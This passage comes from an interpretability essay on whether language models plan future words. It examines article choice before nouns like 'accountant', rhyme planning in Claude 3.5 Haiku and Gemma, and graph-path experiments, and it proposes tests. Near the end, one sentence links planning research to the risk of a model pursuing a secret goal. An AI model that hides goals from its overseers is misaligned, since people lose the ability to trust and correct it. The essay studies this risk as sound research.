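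The test also has a timing problem. After the forced article, the model computes new activations from both the description and the article. It may first settle on "accountant" at that point, or it may have settled on it earlier and now replace it with "bookkeeper". The test shows which noun the model prefers after "a", and only indirectly what it had prepared before.

The results for "is" and "are" show that persistence can be misleading evidence of a plan. Small Qwen-3 models give the correct number even after the wrong verb, but they usually fail to choose "is" themselves, so the number hadn't guided their choice of verb. The base models also give the correct number after the wrong verb, though they never reach high recall on "is". Both can work out the number from the subtraction problem once the verb is written, without having planned it.

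The models with 14 and 32 billion parameters do the opposite and often change the number to match a wrong verb. Weighing several candidates is a poor explanation for this, since the subtraction has only one answer. The same kind of change in an open-ended sentence would suggest that the model had other candidates ready. Hanna and Ameisen say that the cause is unclear, though the large models appear to be more sensitive to agreement. That sensitivity would be enough to explain the change.

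### "Rabbit" and "habit"

Rhyme provides better evidence that a model can hold several candidates. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for both "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated both. The researchers had expected the model to improvise and find a rhyme only at the end.

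They then suppressed the "rabbit" features, and the model wrote toward "habit" instead, with a line such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The line changed several words before the rhyme because, in the original run, the "rabbit" features had promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce "like".

In another experiment, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" taken from a different poem. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break. They also injected "green" or "rabbit" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. With "green" injected, the line after "The silver moon casts its gentle light" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which no longer rhymes.

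The two active features are evidence against the strictest form of commitment, in which the model represents only one word once it starts to prepare. At the line break in this couplet, "habit" was still available, so it is too simple to say that Claude decides on the last word and then works out a sentence that leads to it. A reader commenting on Anthropic's summary of the work, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, interpreted the rhyme result that way.

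It is less clear whether "habit" influenced the line the model wrote. The word may have mattered only once "rabbit" was suppressed. Suppressing "habit" alone would help to decide this. If "like" then became more likely, "habit" must have been pulling the model toward a different sentence.

The two lines also begin with the same three words, "His hunger was", which suit either ending. The model may have kept both rhymes open until the next word, when "like" made it hard to end the line with "habit". An article narrows the choice similarly, since "an" rules out "bookkeeper" but leaves "accountant" and "auditor". On this reading, the model commits gradually as it writes.

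The "green" experiment provides less evidence about commitment. It shows that a feature at the line break can control the ending, but the researchers imposed the word, so the result doesn't show how the model weighs possible words without intervention. One of their examples of a successful "rabbit" injection ends with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature partly represents an animal rather than an exact word. This distinction matters for choosing an article because two words with nearly the same meaning can take different ones, as "lawyer" and "attorney" do.

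Lindsey and colleagues present these cases as proof that such mechanisms exist and don't claim to show how common they are. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, their tools may have missed the features, or the model may not have planned. Their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Preparing for a group of words

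A model could also settle on a property of the later word without choosing the word itself. In their rhyme experiments, Maar and colleagues used steering vectors that represented whole families of rhymes. They computed each vector from averages over 85 lines per family, such as lines ending in "-ight" or "-ing". With Gemma 2 9B, steering changed "Soaring above where true joy will sing" into "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

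To test whether the rest of the line had prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the last word of each second line, hid the couplet's first line, and had the model supply a last word without being told that the text was a poem. All the models produced a word from the right rhyme family more often than chance, which the researchers estimated from how often words from the other families appeared. Lines written under steering did about as well at eliciting the new rhyme as ordinary lines did at eliciting the original one.

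This seems to conflict with Hanna and Ameisen, who found that a steered line was no better than the original at leading to the new rhyme. But they kept steering the model while it chose the last word, which may have hidden any help from the line itself.

The equivalent for articles would be a model that predicts a word starting with a vowel sound but hasn't chosen between "accountant" and "auditor". The rhyme results make this plausible, but the model may still have chosen one word in each couplet. Averaging over many lines removes whatever is specific to any single word, so the vector could represent only a rhyme family even if the model always chose a particular rhyme.

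The rhyme information also seems to be available well before the model uses it. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but affect the next word mostly near the end of the second. Copying the output of only these two heads from a steered run reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering effect in four couplets. A model can therefore carry information about an ending for several words without that information constraining each word it writes.

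### Correct answers that the model does not give

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model keeps information about an answer it doesn't use. They trained small transformers with the same design as the smallest GPT-3 model to find a path through a graph. Each graph had two correct paths from the start to the goal and one decoy path. The paths shared no nodes apart from their ends, so information about one couldn't come from its overlap with another.

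The researchers compressed the model's activations on the graph description into one of a limited number of codes. They did the same for each path, and then measured how much the codes had in common. Mutual information measures how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = Σ *p*(a, b) log [*p*(a, b) / (*p*(a) *p*(b))], summed over all pairs of codes

This measure is zero when the codes are unrelated. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues considered only graphs that the model had solved. They divided the information in the model's activations about the correct path it had not taken by the information about the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the activations were more informative about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

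| Training | Nodes between start and goal | Unused correct path ÷ decoy | Share of paths correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 2 | 7.60 | 92% |
| Next token | 4 | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several future tokens | 2 | 6.29 | 88% |
| Several future tokens | 4 | 1.82 | 85% |

The ratio was above 1 in every case, so training on the next token doesn't force a model to discard the alternatives before it starts to answer. The effect was much weaker on long paths. The model trained to predict several tokens had a higher ratio and better accuracy on long paths, but neither advantage on short ones.

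Information about the unused path could still be a by-product of finding the one the model used. To avoid the decoy, the model has to work out which nodes connect the start to the goal, and doing so may identify both correct paths. In the short task, the activations also contained more information about the node next to the goal than about the first step, as if the model worked backward. A backward search could reach both paths before the model chose between them.

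The measurement also covers activations across the whole graph description and nearly all layers. It doesn't show that the alternative is still active when the model chooses its first step, or that it affects that choice. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. Their models learned only this task, in which two answers are equally good. In English, one noun is usually more likely than the others, so a model may drop weak candidates sooner.

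### What the forecasts leave out

The accurate forecasts in Kim and Lee's experiments are compatible with a hedge, because a single forecast can include both "accountant" and "auditor".

The training target also limits the forecast, because it is the distribution the model gives once the article is in the text. When that article is "an", the model has nearly excluded "bookkeeper", and the map learns to leave it out too. The forecast could therefore omit "bookkeeper" even if the model had been weighing it just before the article. It can show competition between nouns that take the same article, but not the competition that decides between "a" and "an".

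Researchers could avoid this problem by training two maps from the same earlier activation, supplying "an" to one and "a" to the other. If both maps worked well on individual passages, the activation would have to contain information about both nouns that take "an" and nouns that take "a". Researchers would then need to change that information to test whether it affects the choice of article.

### A test where the accounts disagree

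Most experiments on article choice use contexts where one noun is much more likely than any other. In those contexts, a model would usually choose the same article whether it committed to the likeliest noun or weighed all the candidates.

The accounts come apart where the likeliest noun takes one article but most of the total weight takes the other. Both directions are needed, because a general preference for "a" could otherwise pass for a hedge. The probabilities here are invented:

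| Weights before the article | Committed plan | Hedge | Always "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| accountant .40, auditor .05, nouns that take "a" .55 | an | a | a |
| bookkeeper .40, accountant .35, auditor .25 | a | an | a |

The context in the second row is especially useful because a model would not rank "an" first there if it matched the article to its most likely noun or always wrote "a". Ranking "an" first would therefore be good evidence that the model weighs several nouns.

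The difficult part is to find the weights. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) describes a way to measure a model's preferences among a fixed set of answers before it gives one. For each wording of an answer, it adds the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens. It then adds up the probabilities of the different wordings and rescales the answers so that they sum to 1. The score for one wording would be

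score of "an accountant" = ln P("an") + ln P("accountant" after "an")

For articles, this method would be circular, because the probabilities of all phrases that start with "an" must add up to the probability of "an", whatever the model does internally. Suppose a model ignores the upcoming noun and always gives "an" a probability of .5. If it then gives "accountant" a probability of .89 and "auditor" .11, the two phrases have probabilities of .445 and .055. These add up to exactly .5, so the model would seem to have weighed both nouns when choosing the article.

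The weights the model gives to possible nouns have to be measured with a wording that doesn't put "a" or "an" before the noun. Researchers could use the plural, as in "People who handle financial records are", which can continue with "accountants" or "bookkeepers", or a possessive, as in "The person who handles the firm's financial records is the firm's". If the two wordings gave similar weights, researchers could compare those weights with the model's choice between "a" and "an" after "Someone who handles financial records is".

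If the model strongly prefers "a", its top choice might still not show the effect. It would therefore be better to measure the logit of "an" minus the logit of "a" across many contexts. Contexts with the same leading noun but different rivals would be especially informative. If the logit difference changed with the rivals, the model couldn't be relying on the leading noun alone.

Even this would not rule out a direct link from the context to the article that doesn't involve any nouns. The remaining step is to remove the features for the second most likely noun, "bookkeeper". If "an" then became more likely, "bookkeeper" must have been lowering its probability. Removing equally strong features for an unrelated noun would serve as a control.

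None of the studies of "a" and "an" discussed here runs this test. Maar and colleagues come closest, because their materials include neutral questions that either noun in a pair, such as "eye" or "heart", can answer. But counting the articles and nouns in the generated answers wouldn't be enough, because in grammatical answers the share with "an" automatically matches the share with vowel-initial nouns. The questions would be useful if researchers measured the nouns' weights separately, without an article.

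The closest published comparison is the finding that Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't seem to choose line breaks by adding up the probabilities of all the words too long to fit. This is a reason to doubt that models always add up the probabilities of every candidate word, but it isn't strong evidence about articles, because the researchers took those probabilities from text without line breaks, so the model was continuing a different text.

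Studies of human readers face a similar problem. DeLong, Urbach and Kutas reported a graded brain response to articles, which suggests that readers spread their expectations over several words. But an average over many people and sentences could also be graded if each reader guessed a single word and more readers guessed the likelier word. The nine-laboratory replication by Nieuwland and colleagues (2018) didn't reproduce the effect at the article, so the result is uncertain. Researchers can run a language model on the same context repeatedly and get the same activations, so they can examine a single case directly instead of inferring it from an average over readers.

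### Whether looking one word ahead is planning

Hanna and Ameisen describe planning as reasoning about which actions will achieve a goal, and in what order. For experiments, they instead use two causal conditions, which require a representation of "accountant" to help produce both the noun and a suitable context. Choosing "an" because "accountant" is coming can meet both conditions, and they call this simple planning. This definition is useful because researchers can test it by changing the representation.

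The objection to calling this planning is that very little of the original idea remains. In the accountant circuit, features for a noun activate features for an article. The model doesn't have to compare courses of action or work out the order of steps. A calibrated next-token predictor already has to take likely nouns into account, so one can describe the behavior fully as good prediction. Under Nainani and colleagues' stricter definition, the simplest article case wouldn't be planning.

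Some researchers doubt that language models can plan at all. Maar and colleagues cite Kambhampati and colleagues, who argue that a system that takes constant time for each token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues reply that models may still use simpler, heuristic planning, as people do when they speak. The time limit is a serious objection to claims about long chains of steps, but it matters much less for articles, because a single pass through the layers is enough to connect a description with a noun and the noun with "an".

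Part of the disagreement comes from incompatible definitions. Wu and colleagues looked for computation that helps only with later tokens, so by their definition a representation of "accountant" that helps predict "an" as the next word would be ordinary next-token prediction. Hanna and Ameisen require this kind of help for backward planning.

Definitions of planning also differ on whether a model can be planning while it is still weighing several nouns. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that a good planner keeps several possible futures open and compares them before committing. On that view, a model that weighs "accountant" against "bookkeeper" is closer to planning than one that commits to one noun immediately. Under Hanna and Ameisen's conditions, a representation of "bookkeeper" that lowers the probability of "an" is a plan only if it also causes the model to write "bookkeeper".

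One practical reason to keep the broader term "planning" is that articles give researchers a simple setting for developing methods to find hidden plans, and those methods may also work on longer plans. In a small experiment with harder questions, Maar and colleagues found signs that Gemma 3 27B prepares for an answer several tokens ahead, with the verb agreeing with the answer before it appears. But the term can also suggest more than the evidence supports. Hanna and Ameisen connect planning with the risk that a model could pursue a secret goal, yet they found little complex planning in Qwen-3 and no single mechanism that serves every task. A model that can match "an" to "accountant" may be unable to pursue a longer plan, and the article experiments haven't even established that it has settled on "accountant".
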